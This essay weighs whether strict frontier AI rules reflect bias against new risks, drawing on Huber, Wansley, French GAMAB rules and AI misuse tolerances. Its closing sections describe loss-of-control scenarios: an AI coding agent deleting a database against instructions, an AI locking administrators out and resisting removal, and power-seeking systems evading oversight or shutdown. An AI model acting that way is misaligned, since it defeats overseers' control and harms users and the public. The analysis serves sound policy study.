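# Frontier AI as a new source of old hazards and as a new class of hazard

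## New sources, new hazards and the charge of bias against new risks

Frontier AI usually means general-purpose AI models that can handle a wide variety of tasks and that match or exceed the best models of their time. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) point out in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that each advance changes which models meet this definition.

Two of the dangers people fear from frontier AI have little in common. In the first, a model helps an untrained person make a pathogen that biologists have known for decades. If the person releases it and the attack works, the result is an epidemic, and humanity has long experience of epidemics. In the second, a model escapes its operators' control, copies itself to computers they cannot reach, and pursues an aim they never gave it, and they cannot readily stop or correct it. Nobody chose that outcome, and no older industry has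 an obviously similar record from which a regulator could estimate how often to expect it or how much of it the public will tolerate.

Critics of strict AI rules accuse regulators of new-risk bias, the tendency to regulate new sources of risk more strictly than old ones that are at least as dangerous. On that basis they raise a consistency objection, that a strict limit on AI risk is unjustified if the same authorities accept equal risks from other sources. The argument is decades older than frontier AI, and a sharp early version of it dates from 1983.

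### Hazards, sources and tolerances

A hazard is a kind of harm that can happen, such as an epidemic or a power-grid failure, whatever causes it. The source of a hazard is the activity, product or actor that makes it more likely. One hazard can have many sources. An epidemic, for example, may begin in a market, in a laboratory or with a terrorist. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) summarises a different usage, from the international standards body ISO, in which a hazard is a risk source with an inherent property that can cause harm, such as high voltage or a pathogenic agent. On that usage the microbe is the hazard and the epidemic is its consequence. Here it is more convenient to use the word for the harm, because we can then ask separately whether the harm is new and whether its source is new.

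A risk tolerance is the most risk, as probability and severity of harm, that a regulator or company will accept. In its simplest form it reads:

*The probability of harm of at least S, over a stated period, must not exceed p.*

S may be a number of deaths or a sum of money. Koessler and colleagues collect examples from older industries. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and as broadly acceptable below one in a million. The operator must make any risk between the two figures as low as reasonably practicable.

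Such risk limits mean little unless we know which hazards they cover. The American aerospace industry once had separate limits of 30 in a million per rocket launch for explosive debris, toxic release and blast. It later replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. The new limit was more than three times as high as each of the old ones, but the total risk allowed rose only from 90 to 100 in a million.

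Frontier AI companies seldom state a tolerance in this form. Most rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of performance that trigger extra safety measures but do not specify how likely or severe the harm would be. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company a score of 4% for setting a risk tolerance. The company had promised to bring risk to an "appropriate" or "acceptable" level without defining either word. It offered no criterion for risk from misalignment, meaning AI systems that pursue aims their makers did not intend.

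With sources and hazards apart, old and new can combine in four ways:

| | Old hazard | New hazard |
|---|---|---|
| **Old source** | Coal smoke that causes lung disease | Plastics that leach chemicals which interfere with hormones |
| **New source** | An AI model that helps someone make a known pathogen | An AI system that escapes its operators' control |

The legal scholar Matthew Wansley gives the example of the plastics in *Regulation of Emerging Risks* (2016). Their hazard is new only in that scientists discovered it late.

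Writers on AI risk often separate existing hazards that AI worsens from new hazards that it creates. In the *International AI Safety Report*, a review with an advisory panel of nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) list cyberattacks and biological weapons under malicious use, and loss of control under malfunctions. Koessler and colleagues contrast cyberattacks, where AI worsens an existing risk, with "rogue AI scenarios", where it creates a new one. For cyberattacks, they would usually set the limit on marginal risk, the risk that AI adds.

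Bengio and colleagues report that several developers released models in 2025 with additional safeguards, after testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. A critic might call these safeguards a double standard, given how much help novices can find elsewhere.

### Screening and standard setting

Peter Huber's *Exorcists vs. Gatekeepers in Risk Regulation* (1983) made the general case against treating new risks more harshly than old ones. Huber, who had a doctorate in mechanical engineering, was then a law clerk at the US Supreme Court. The essay appeared in the journal of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favours free markets.

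American agencies had two ways of regulating danger. Under standard setting, a firm can operate without advance permission, and the agency must be able to show that the risk justifies any rule it imposes. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) regulated workplaces this way. Under screening, a firm must show that its product is safe before selling it, as drug makers must do with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). OSHA and the FDA dealt with chemically similar poisons.

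Huber argued that whether regulators used screening or standards depended on the age of the source. Cars and coal plants faced standards, while aircraft faced screening and nuclear plants needed licences. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had to screen major new chemicals but merely set standards for those already in use. The FDA likewise had separate rules for natural foods, new additives and a list of substances "generally recognized as safe". Substances got onto that list by being familiar to scientists in the late 1950s. Lawyers call this grandfathering, which means exempting what already exists from rules that new sources must meet. Huber acknowledged exceptions, such as the Clean Air Act, which mixed both procedures, but thought the match between age and procedure was remarkably close.

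The burden of proof matters most. OSHA had tried to shift it to employers. Under a policy it was developing, they would have had to prove that any exposure to a chemical that causes cancer in animals was safe, and its limit on benzene, a carcinogenic solvent, reflected the same thinking. In 1980 the Supreme Court rejected this approach and required OSHA to show that its rule would reduce a "significant risk". The FDA, by contrast, can turn down a food additive simply because it does not know whether the additive is safe. So a product in the wide range between proven safety and proven danger can stay on the market if it is old but is kept off if it is new, even if the evidence about the two is identical.

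The cost of evidence is divided the same way, and under screening the applicant pays. If tests for a pesticide cost $20 million and the maker expects to earn only $19 million from selling it, the maker will not submit it to the agency, however harmless it is. Huber thought this also explained why nuclear plants kept growing larger and pesticides less specific, since a firm can spread the cost of one approval over more sales.

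Delay hurts the applicant too, which earns nothing on its research spending and loses patent time while the agency deliberates. Under standard setting, a firm benefits from delay because it can carry on as before until a rule takes effect.

Statutes governing old risks also limited how much regulation could cost. In the cotton-dust case of 1981, the Supreme Court upheld a standard that, by OSHA's estimate, would leave 15% of textile workers with byssinosis, a lung disease. A stricter standard would not have been "feasible", which the Court took to mean that it would threaten the industry as a whole. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had no comparable duty to consider economic damage when it withheld a licence.

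### Why legislators shut new risks out

People had offered several explanations for this double standard. One was that legislators screen new things because less is known about them. Huber replied that experts also lacked good information about asbestos and wood fires. Another was that rare catastrophes frighten people more than common causes of death do, but old sources cause rare catastrophes too. The economist Robert Crandall had suggested that the old industrial states of the American North were protecting themselves against the newer ones of the South. Huber found this somewhat more convincing but still thought the main cause was simpler.

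Congress believed that excluding a new risk was cheaper than reducing an old one by the same amount. Cleaning up an existing industry takes money and annoys both the firms that pay and the customers who lose a familiar product. Excluding a new product sacrifices only the benefits it would have brought. Those can be large, and Huber's example was drugs that patients elsewhere could take years before Americans could. But the patients who lose out rarely know it, so they rarely write to their representatives. A legislator who weighs the political consequences will therefore tend to leave the old risk alone and keep the new one out.

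Early intervention adds errors of its own. Nobody can say what a new technology will be good for. A century before Huber wrote, campaigners wanted to ban vaccination without any idea that it would eradicate smallpox. There is also no record of injuries from which to estimate the danger, so a frightened public can easily overestimate it. Strict rules may then increase the fear, because people infer from them that the product must be dangerous and demand more.

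Together, these habits can leave people less safe than weaker rules would. A society that is determined to reduce risk, and finds it easiest to do so by excluding new products, will keep its older and more dangerous ones.

### Comparing a new product with what it replaces

Sweeteners were Huber's clearest case. Scientists suspected that saccharin carried some risk, and Congress had passed a special act to keep it legal. Aspartame, a newer sweetener, waited ten years for approval. The FDA had to find that aspartame met an absolute level of safety, and could not lawfully approve it on the ground that it was safer than saccharin. Yet saccharin was the realistic alternative for most buyers of diet drinks during those ten years.

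The United States banned a third sweetener, cyclamate, and kept saccharin, while Canada did the reverse, so one country banned the safer product. Once the FDA had judged both substances carcinogenic, it had no legal power to consider which was worse.

Huber's remedy was for agencies to compare each new product with what it would replace. He argued that most new products do not add to the total danger, because people use them in place of something else. He wanted to rebuild agencies around "risk markets", so that a single body would weigh nuclear power against coal, or plastic bottles against glass ones that sometimes explode. The agency could then use the old risk as its benchmark and would not have to define absolute safety.

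*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) argues that regulators should generally target what AI systems do and the consequences, rather than the techniques they use. It draws a parallel with crop regulation. Mutagenic crops, which breeders make by exposing seeds to radiation or chemicals, may be at least as risky as genetically modified crops, but genetic modification is newer and faces stricter rules.

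One complaint about comparing risks is that nobody can measure them well enough. Huber answered that if this were so, regulating them would be futile, since one cannot rationally control what one cannot measure. But an inspector can rationally require a containment building or a second lock without knowing the probability of an accident. Huber's comparison also depends on measuring the risks, so the answer helps only where decent estimates exist.

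The other complaint is that risks differ in kind. People may want stricter control of cancer than of other illnesses, or think a rare catastrophe worse than the same number of scattered deaths, or want special treatment for technologies that terrorists could exploit. Huber replied that trying to honour all these distinctions would paralyse an agency with finite resources, and that under the existing system paralysis would itself keep new risks out and old ones in. This is a strong warning about administration, but it does not show that the distinctions are mistaken. Two of them, catastrophe and terrorism, are central to the worry about AI and pathogens. Someone who thinks deaths in a deliberate epidemic are worse than the same number of traffic deaths will reject the consistency objection on that ground, before any risks have been estimated.

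Huber's argument rests on the factual claim that new technologies are almost uniformly safer than the ones they replace. He repeated the claim in a later essay, *The Bhopalization of American Tort Law*, but there wrote "on average". The 1983 essay supports it with well-chosen cases and does not count how often new technologies are safer. The claim is plausible for sweeteners and bottles, but it may not hold for a technology with few predecessors.

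### Two premises

Huber's argument depends on two premises. The comparison premise is that there is an old risk similar in kind to the new one, at a level society already accepts. The substitution premise is that the new thing takes the place of the old one. Huber's examples satisfy both so easily that the premises need little defense.

A little arithmetic shows how much depends on substitution. Let *r*(old) be the risk from one unit of use of the old product, *r*(new) the risk from one unit of the new, and *s* the share of new use that displaces old use. Allowing the new product then changes the total risk, for each unit of its use, by

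*r*(new) − *s* × *r*(old).

If every unit of the new product displaces a unit of the old one, *s* is 1, and total risk falls whenever the new product is safer. If the new product is half as dangerous but only three in ten units displace an old one, each new unit used raises total risk by a fifth of the risk of an old unit. If *s* is 0, the new product adds all of its risk to the total, even if it is safer than the old one.

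Governments already live with some risk of epidemics from laboratories, published science and the trade in biological materials, which gives the comparison premise some support for a model that helps someone make a known pathogen. But existing tolerances are inconsistent. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the accepted probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million per year to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and the country. A demand that AI meet "the" existing standard could therefore justify limits that differ by a factor of 100,000.

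The substitution argument looks weaker in the pathogen case. Some people who ask a model a dangerous question would otherwise have found the answer in a textbook, and for them the model replaces an older source. But a person who would have failed with the textbook and succeeds with the model adds to the danger. Koessler and colleagues give another reason why consistency may still be worth having. If limits for different dangers use the same unit, such as expected deaths, companies and regulators can spread their safety effort evenly instead of putting too much into one danger and neglecting another. This reasoning does not depend on substitution, but it still applies only to risks that someone can estimate and compare.

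The charge of bias against new risks rests on two premises that are doubtful when an AI system escapes its operators' control. There is no obvious accepted level of such escapes, and it is hard to name an existing danger that an escape would replace. AI in general may well displace older dangers, as a car that crashes less often would. That benefit can be weighed against the risk, but it doesn't show how much loss of control people already tolerate.

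### New risks that agencies leave alone

Huber assumed that regulators treat new things more strictly than old ones. But Wansley, writing 33 years later, found that American agencies had barely regulated three prominent new technologies.

An agency bears the burden of proof when it issues an ordinary rule. It must answer public comments with reasons, show that the benefits justify the costs, and defend the result in court. Each step takes information that the agency lacks when a technology is new, so it waits. Meanwhile the industry grows, hires lobbyists and creates jobs, and the public gets used to the product. By the time the agency has the evidence, a strict rule may be politically impossible. Wansley calls this entrenchment.

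Fracking, which releases oil and gas by injecting liquid into rock under pressure, spread quickly in the 2000s. In 2005 Congress exempted most of it from the permit rules that protect drinking water. In 2015 a federal judge in Wyoming suspended a rule that would have made companies disclose the chemicals they used on federal and tribal land, stressing that there was no confirmed case of fracking contaminating groundwater. But a draft EPA assessment that year found specific cases of contaminated drinking-water wells, though no widespread effect. A campaign group estimated that the firms' annual lobbying spending rose from $29.1 million in 2001 to $110.2 million in 2010.

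Self-driving cars met even less resistance. The federal road-safety agency had broad power to set vehicle standards, but by the time of Wansley's article it had only conducted research and issued voluntary guidelines, partly because it feared that premature rules would slow safer technology. Wansley shared some of that fear, and wanted controlled testing so that one negligent firm's crash would not turn the public against the whole industry.

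E-cigarettes illustrate both Huber's argument and Wansley's. A 2009 statute requires review before sale for any tobacco product that was not on the American market by 15 February 2007. The statute screens new products and grandfathers old ones, which favours conventional cigarettes, part of a class of products that kills more than 480,000 Americans a year, over a new product that might help smokers quit. In practice, e-cigarettes went on sale without this review. The FDA first tried to treat them as unapproved drug devices, lost in court, and did not propose to bring them under the tobacco statute until April 2014. The share of high-school students who had used one in the previous month rose from 1.5% in 2011 to 13.4% in 2014, and the big tobacco firms bought into the business.

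Wansley admits that the general claim cannot be proved in the abstract and rests it on these cases, so it is no better quantified than Huber's. The two accounts can be reconciled, because Huber describes what happens when a legislature requires approval for a new technology and puts an agency in charge of granting it. Fracking and self-driving cars needed no such approval, and the agencies responsible had to justify any rule themselves, as they would for an old technology. How a new source of risk is regulated may depend less on its novelty than on whether an existing statute happens to cover it. Similarly, although the hormone hazard from plastics was a recent discovery, Wansley doubted that an agency could impose a moratorium, because the industry was old enough to fight one.

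Wansley proposed letting agencies run experiments with a new technology and suspend its use elsewhere until they had the results. The article makes an exception for catastrophic risks, for which randomised experiments may be neither feasible nor ethical. That exception would cover most of what people fear from frontier AI.

American states so far seem to have treated AI more like fracking than like aspartame. According to *Regulating AI* (2026), state policy discussions began after AI was already in wide use, and official reports presented the technology as unavoidable and its harms as something for regulation to repair. The paper contrasts this with the precautionary principle, under which a technology's promoters would have to produce evidence that its benefits justify its spread. That would be stricter than the FDA's treatment of aspartame, whose makers had to show only that it was safe.

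## The case for holding AI misuse to existing tolerances

Critics of strict AI rules have their strongest case on misuse, meaning deliberate harm done with the help of an AI system. Suppose criminals lock a hospital's computers and a patient dies because the doctors cannot see the test results. The loss is the same whether the criminals learned their methods from a manual or had a model write the code. The same is true of an engineered epidemic, whether its maker used a textbook, a search engine or a chatbot. If a government spends ten times as much to prevent the AI-assisted death as to prevent the other, only because the tool is new, people die whom the extra money could have saved elsewhere.

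In full, the argument runs:

1. How bad a death is does not depend on which tool the attacker used.
2. Money, skilled staff and political attention are limited, so what society devotes to one tool it cannot devote to another.
3. Governments already tolerate some risk that people will cause epidemics or cyberattacks with textbooks, search engines and ordinary software.
4. If the tolerance for AI misuse is much stricter than that, society pays much more for each AI-assisted death it prevents than for each death by older means.
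5. Moving some of the effort to the older means would save more lives at the same cost.

The conclusion is that the tolerance for AI misuse should be no stricter than the tolerance for other sources of the same hazard, unless someone can point to a relevant difference.

Suppose $10 million of extra safeguards on AI models would prevent one expected death, and the same sum spent on hospital networks would prevent five. A rule requiring the money to be spent on models would then result in four more expected deaths. Huber made this complaint about new products in general, and it applies well to AI misuse because the hazards are old and the harm is easy to compare across sources.

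People who favour AI regulation accept part of this reasoning. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) argues that limits on misuse should rest on expected harm, the probability of each outcome multiplied by its severity. It breaks cyber and biological risk into scenarios and, in each, separates the harm that would happen without AI from the harm AI adds.

### Equal levels and equal prices

Older industries use several methods to treat similar risks consistently. In *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, Behrens and Özcan compare nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation, and find that government agencies commonly define the acceptable level of risk in all four. American nuclear operators must keep the probability of damage to a reactor's core below one in 10,000 per reactor-year, which equalises the level of risk across companies. British nuclear regulators rely more on the "as low as reasonably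 practicable" test, which lets an operator stop when further reductions would cost disproportionately more than they are worth. This comes closer to equalising how much operators spend for each reduction in risk.

Tolerating the same number of deaths from each source can conflict with applying the same spending limit per life saved. Suppose models and search engines each lead to ten expected deaths a year. A filter would halve the deaths from models for $5 million, or $1 million per life saved. Halving the deaths from search engines would cost $500 million, or $100 million per life. A government willing to pay up to $10 million per life would require the filter and leave search engines alone. It would tolerate five deaths from models and ten from search engines without passing up any lives it could save within its limit.

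So the fourth step of the argument is only sometimes true. A stricter tolerance for AI misuse costs more per life saved if AI risk is as hard to reduce as the older risk. If AI risk is easier to reduce, the premise that all deaths count equally supports a stricter limit on AI. The best conclusion for the argument's supporters is therefore that society should not pay far more to prevent a death just because the attacker used AI.

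It is also hard to check whether AI currently faces the stricter tolerance, because AI companies seldom state a tolerance in full and no one has published a permitted number of deaths from the misuse of textbooks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* reports that the developer xAI has a numerical threshold for harm from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism, set at more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, but the threshold specifies only the size of the harm and not its acceptable probability.

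### What GAMAB would ask of an AI model

French rail transport has a well-developed consistency rule called GAMAB, for *globalement au moins aussi bon* ("overall at least as good"). The current regulations use a variant, GAME, in which the last word is *équivalent*. Ziosi and colleagues compare the rule to AI companies' judgements of marginal risk. A 2017 decree requires new metros and tramways, and changes to old ones, to give passengers, staff and third parties at least the existing level of safety or that of comparable systems. The builder must also take account of later improvements in engineering practice. A 2003 decree had already imposed the duty on urban lines, according to STRMTG, the French state's technical service for ski lifts and guided transport.

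Under STRMTG's *Principe GAME (Globalement au moins équivalent)* (2022), a builder can meet the duty by following recognised standards, comparing the new system with an existing one, or analysing the risk of each potential accident directly. For a comparison, the reference system must have run for at least two years without an accident or near miss that exposed a safety defect. It must also do a similar job in similar conditions, so a metro must be compared with another metro and a tramway with another tramway. The builder then lists every difference between the two systems and deals with any that makes the new one less safe.

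Under a rule like GAMAB, a company that wants to release a model able to answer questions about microbiology might name a search engine as its reference. It would list what the model can do that the search engine cannot, such as working out why a user's experiment failed. For each ability on the list, it would have to show that a successful attack was no more likely as a result, or add safeguards until that was true.

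STRMTG's restrictions would deny the critics much of what this rule seems to offer them. A builder may not count the lives that a new tramway saves by drawing people out of their cars, because STRMTG thinks such credits would lower the safety of future systems. Huber's case for new products relied on this kind of gain. An AI company under the French rule could not defend a model by showing that its users would otherwise have turned to something more dangerous.

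A builder also may not offset a higher risk of collective accidents, such as derailments, with a lower risk of individual ones, such as trains hitting pedestrians. By analogy, saving many lives one at a time through better medical advice would not justify a model that raised the risk of an epidemic. Ziosi and colleagues describe a looser, general risk-management version of the principle, which allows one risk to rise if another falls by more.

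STRMTG has already had to adapt the principle to an unfamiliar technology. Its 2025 guide for automated road vehicles, *Principe « GAME » Globalement Au Moins Équivalent*, requires the reference to be of the same type, so an automated system must be compared with another automated system. An assessor may accept a different kind of transport as the reference for components the two share. Where no comparable system exists, the builder must do a specific safety study. French law also bars automated systems from carrying dangerous goods, which human drivers carry every day. A critic could fairly ask whether this ban is new-risk bias in the country that wrote the consistency rule.

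Both guides exclude deliberate harm. GAMAB does not cover suspect packages or vandalism, and a separate analysis covers cyberattacks on automated vehicles. Supporters of the consistency argument can reply that this only reflects how French officials divide up their work. Even so, GAMAB is a precedent for treating accidents consistently, and extending it to deliberate harm requires a separate argument.

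### Who argues this way about AI

In AI policy, the argument grew out of a dispute about open models, whose developers publish the weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) so that anyone can run or modify them. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises a policy brief in which Rishi Bommasani, Sayash Kapoor and others urged people to judge open models against closed models or existing technologies.

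Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned this advice into a method. An analyst identifies the threat and the likely attackers, then describes the risk and the defences that exist without open models. The analyst then sets out the evidence that open models add risk, how hard the added risk is to defend against, and the assumptions behind the analysis. They checked seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse, and found the analysis incomplete in six. The biosecurity study, for example, showed that open models can give accurate information about potential pandemic pathogens, but the same information was already on the internet.

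The method does not always lead to leniency. Kapoor and colleagues applied it to automated tools that search software for weaknesses and to fake sexual images of real people. Attackers had long had programs for finding software flaws, and defenders could use the new tools too, with better access to their own systems. Kapoor and colleagues judged the added risk from these tools to be low as of February 2024, and expected such judgements to change as models improved. Image editing was also old, but open models let people with no special skill make sexual images of a particular person, sometimes on a phone, and the safeguards were easy to remove. They judged that added risk considerable and hard to defend against.

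Kapoor and colleagues supplied the comparison that the consistency argument needs, but they did not themselves conclude that AI should face no special limits. They noted that their method is not a complete basis for release decisions, because it does not weigh the added risk against the benefits of release. It also leaves out risks that nobody has yet imagined, and they set aside scenarios in which AI systems take over.

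Other writers want existing law applied to what people do with AI. Dickinson (2026) writes in *Law Proofing the Future* that "Fraud is still fraud. Harm is still harm." The general law of injury, contract and crime covers new tools as well as old ones, and Dickinson argues that statutes written for a particular technology tend to protect big incumbents, because those firms are best placed to shape them. *Rules for Robots*, by the Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI), an American free-market think tank, would require officials to show that a problem exists before they regulate. That would put AI under the burden of proof that Huber associated with old risks. But CEI accepts that longer-term existential risks will probably need special and perhaps more aggressive treatment.

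Rules aimed at uses are also harder to evade, according to *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*. If a rule covers only one technique, people can switch to another and cause the same harm. A limit on models alone might push a determined attacker towards other software.

General law works well for fraud, where losses are often modest and courts can punish the offender or order repayment. It works less well for an attack that kills thousands, since no court can compensate the dead and the attacker may not expect to survive. Defenders of general law can reply that governments should strengthen controls on the physical steps of an attack, wherever the attacker got the information. Kapoor and colleagues likewise suggest that information may not be the main obstacle to a biological attack, and that more effective interventions may be available at later stages.

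The computer scientist Konstantine Arkoudas, in *On AI Ethics and Regulation*, compares AI with ordinary software, which has played a part in several disasters. Faulty flight-control software was a main cause of two Boeing 737 Max crashes that killed 346 people. The 2003 blackout in the north-eastern United States and Canada affected 50 million people and contributed to nearly 100 deaths. One estimate puts the cost of poor software to the United States at $2.41 trillion or more. Yet there has never been a general outcry to regulate software, while calls to regulate AI are multiplying.

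Arkoudas concludes in *AI Risks vs the Risks of Plain Bad Code* that regulators should target problems rather than technologies. The law punishes killing with knives but does not restrict making them. Criminals launder money with cryptocurrency, but they launder more with cash. Arkoudas cites research which found that rules requiring banks to check their customers affect less than 0.1% of criminal finances and cost over a hundred times what the authorities recover. These findings bear on proposals to make AI companies screen their users, although the sums recovered do not measure how much crime the checks deter.

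The software comparison has weaknesses. Arkoudas's cases are accidents, so they are weak evidence of how much deliberate attack society tolerates. As Arkoudas acknowledges, aviation authorities already regulate the software in aircraft and the FDA regulates the software in medical devices, so some of the worst disasters on the list happened under strict rules. The tally also dates from 2024, when models were much weaker than they are now. Because the technology is changing so fast, its past damage is a poor guide to the damage it could do next year.

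### Levelling up and levelling down

If the rule for AI is ten times as strict as the rule for an equal older risk, a government can make the two consistent by loosening the AI rule or tightening the older one. French regulators limit the probability of serious reactor damage to one in 100,000 per reactor-year, which is ten times as strict as the American limit. Someone who wants the two countries to be consistent can't tell from these figures which one should change its limit.

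Arkoudas's own comparison could support tighter tolerances. Arkoudas asks readers to imagine high-rise buildings collapsing across America, and expects that the public would demand reform until it came. If software failures are comparable, that suggests software deserves more regulation. STRMTG takes a similar position on the reference system used to judge a new transport line. The new line cannot open if it only matches an unsafe old one, and the builder must check the old system against current standards even if its record is good.

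Defenders of existing tolerances have a good reply to the proposal to tighten the rules on older sources instead. That would mean restricting textbooks, search engines and published biology, which would greatly harm science and free expression. Few people want that, so in practice the choice is between a strict AI rule and one that matches the lax treatment of older sources. Until someone proposes a realistic way to tighten the old rules, defenders can argue that calls to do so are an excuse for leaving the inconsistency in place.

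But this reply depends on how difficult and restrictive control is, which varies by source. A publisher cannot withhold one paragraph from one dangerous reader. A company that runs its own model can refuse a request for help with a pathogen and still answer most questions about biology. If refusals are accurate, they save lives while restricting legitimate use much less than censoring libraries would, so a government can consistently require refusals and reject library censorship. If refusals also stop many legitimate researchers, the case for holding AI to existing tolerances is stronger. Misuse of open models is harder to control, since users can train the safeguards away and the developer cannot recall a published copy.

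The second step of the argument, about limited resources, is also weaker than it looks. AI companies provide much of the money for model safeguards, and a company that cut this spending would not give the savings to hospitals for better network security. A strict AI rule might therefore save lives without taking anything from other efforts. Defenders of the argument can answer that safeguards still raise prices for customers and delay access to useful systems, including for patients. People also die when medical research is delayed, though it is hard to identify them. This seems right, but it changes the claim to one that the burdens of safeguards outweigh their benefits, which requires estimates of both.

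### Risks that nobody accepted

The third step of the argument treats the existing level of risk as one that society tolerates, but sometimes society has only failed to deal with it. Behrens and Özcan note that the United States first introduced safety guidelines and procedures for federally owned dams in 1978, after several major failures, including the collapse of the Teton Dam in 1976. A builder who argued in 1975 that a new kind of structure should be as safe as the average federal dam would have mistaken a gap in the rules for a considered standard.

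Several writers on AI therefore ask who chose a tolerance and how. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) holds that regulators should in principle set the tolerance through democratically legitimate processes, and that developers should justify any significant departure from the norms of other industries. The second requirement gives the consistency argument some official standing, but it applies equally to developers who want a looser limit. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) argues that no major jurisdiction has yet made a public decision on acceptable failure rates for high-risk AI. It finds no consensus to copy for some uses, such as emergency response.

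Defenders of existing tolerances can argue that leaving a risk alone for a long time is also a decision. Legislators have known for generations that libraries contain dangerous information, and have kept them open because they value the rest of the collections. This argument is convincing for textbooks but less so for hospital networks with outdated software, where nobody seems to have weighed the risk and found it worth taking.

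Misuse raises a further difficulty. Regulators accept a certain risk of reactor damage when they announce a limit and license plants that meet it. Governments forbid all biological attacks, so the risk that remains is residual, meaning the part that their preventive measures did not remove. Similarly, a city that had 50 murders last year did not permit them, and the maker of a new product that would add five could not defend it by pointing to the existing 50.

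European lawmakers faced a version of this problem when they drafted the AI Act. The Commission's proposal required companies to reduce the residual risks of high-risk systems "as far as possible". In *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023) called the requirement unworkable if interpreted narrowly. They preferred the Parliament's amendments, which introduced reasonableness and cost-benefit analysis, and wanted regulators and affected people to help decide what counts as acceptable. A duty to reduce risk as far as possible sets no stopping point, so officials end up choosing one anyway.

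Those who would hold AI misuse to existing tolerances can best defend that standard for murder and biological attack by pointing to what governments spend on prevention. A city accepts no murders, but it doesn't spend its whole budget on preventing them, and the point where it stops shows roughly what it will pay to save one more life. A government that will pay that much per life to stop an attacker with a textbook has no obvious reason to pay a hundred times more to stop an attacker with an AI model.

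This reply supports the argument about price, but not the claim that AI should be allowed to add as much risk as other sources already do. It could also justify stricter safeguards than the critics may expect. The relevant price is what governments pay to prevent mass-casualty attacks, which may be far more than they pay to prevent road deaths. If they already spend heavily to keep dangerous pathogens away from terrorists, then model safeguards that cost the same per expected life saved are consistent with existing policy, even if they are much stricter than the rules for ordinary software.

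## The case that loss of control is a new class of hazard

Critics of strict limits on AI misuse can point to older sources of the same harm, such as textbooks, but loss of control has no obvious equivalent. People who regard it as a new class of hazard argue that no older product escapes its operators and works against their attempts to recover it, so regulators cannot be treating such a product more leniently than AI. The strength of this argument depends on what counts as losing control, and the examples people give range from a deleted database to human extinction.

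### Three degrees of lost control

Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as one or more general-purpose AI systems coming to operate outside anyone's control, when regaining it would be extremely costly or impossible. They focus on active loss of control, in which a system evades or disables oversight, rather than passive loss, in which people hand over so many decisions to AI that they can no longer supervise them. For an active loss to happen, a system needs certain capabilities, such as concealing what it does and carrying out long plans, and a tendency to use them against people's intentions. Someone must also deploy it where it has the opportunity to do so, and an agent with access to cloud computing has far more opportunity than a customer-service chatbot.

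Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) make finer distinctions in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, written for Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios of lost control, of which only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate an economic cost. They placed these on two scales: severity, which is how many people the event harms and how badly, and persistence, which is how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it has begun. They used these scales to distinguish three degrees of loss of control.

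A deviation is harmful but easy to contain. In one case, an AI coding system wiped a production database after its users told it to change nothing. Stix and colleagues set the upper limit of this degree at about $1.4 billion of damage, the US government's 2011 threshold for a national-level cyberattack on data, adjusted for inflation. They do not think a deviation is really loss of control.

A bounded loss of control does great damage, and people can end it only with difficulty and perhaps heavy losses. Stix and colleagues cite a scenario by Kalra and Boudreaux in which an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, and hospitals and ports slow drastically. People eventually take the systems offline, but the AI resists removal and recovery is slow.

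Loss of control in the strict sense is permanent and as severe as possible, with human extinction the clearest case. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, describes how something like this could happen. Companies build systems that make plans, beat the best humans at tasks that confer power, and accurately model the effects of gaining power over people. Some of these systems have flawed objectives but look attractive enough to deploy. They seek power in ways nobody intended, together cause more than a trillion dollars of damage, and permanently disempower humanity. Carlsmith regards that outcome as an existential catastrophe even if people survive it.

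The two definitions have moved closer together. Stix and colleagues worked from the 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, whose wording was "no clear path to regaining control". They noted that this left unclear whether cases with a slow and expensive recovery would count. The 2026 wording includes cases where recovery is "extremely costly", so it covers bounded losses as well as strict ones, but still not the deleted database.

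European rules are harder to classify. The code of practice accompanying the EU's AI Act refers to people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Taken literally, this wording would cover an AI system that cheats on a test, though Stix and colleagues doubt that the drafters meant it to.

The Apollo scheme measures persistence poorly. Stix and colleagues used the same cost estimate for severity and persistence, so each scenario gets the same score on both scales. A system that copied itself to thousands of computers and then did very little would have cost little so far, so it would score low on persistence even though it would be nearly impossible to remove. People who fear loss of control worry about this sort of case.

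Loss of control is not a new hazard if control is defined broadly enough. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By that definition, a society that can no longer feed itself has lost control, whatever the cause, and Chin and colleagues accept that such losses have long been possible. The definition helps work out what people would miss if AI disrupted their lives, but it is too broad to help a regulator decide whether escaped AI systems are a new problem. The argument for novelty concerns active loss of control, in the bounded and strict degrees.

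### Accidents that adapt

Carlsmith observes that the damage from a plane crash or nuclear meltdown "remains passive". Contamination is hard to clean up, but it isn't trying to spread. By contrast, a capable system that makes plans would have a reason to acquire resources and avoid being switched off, because power is useful for almost any objective. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) draws the same contrast with oil spills and calls power-seeking AIs with goals of their own "uniquely adversarial".

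None of this requires a conscious machine. Bengio and colleagues define the relevant capabilities by a system's observable outputs and their effects. A system pursues an outcome, in this sense, if it selects actions that advance the outcome and selects other actions when something blocks those.

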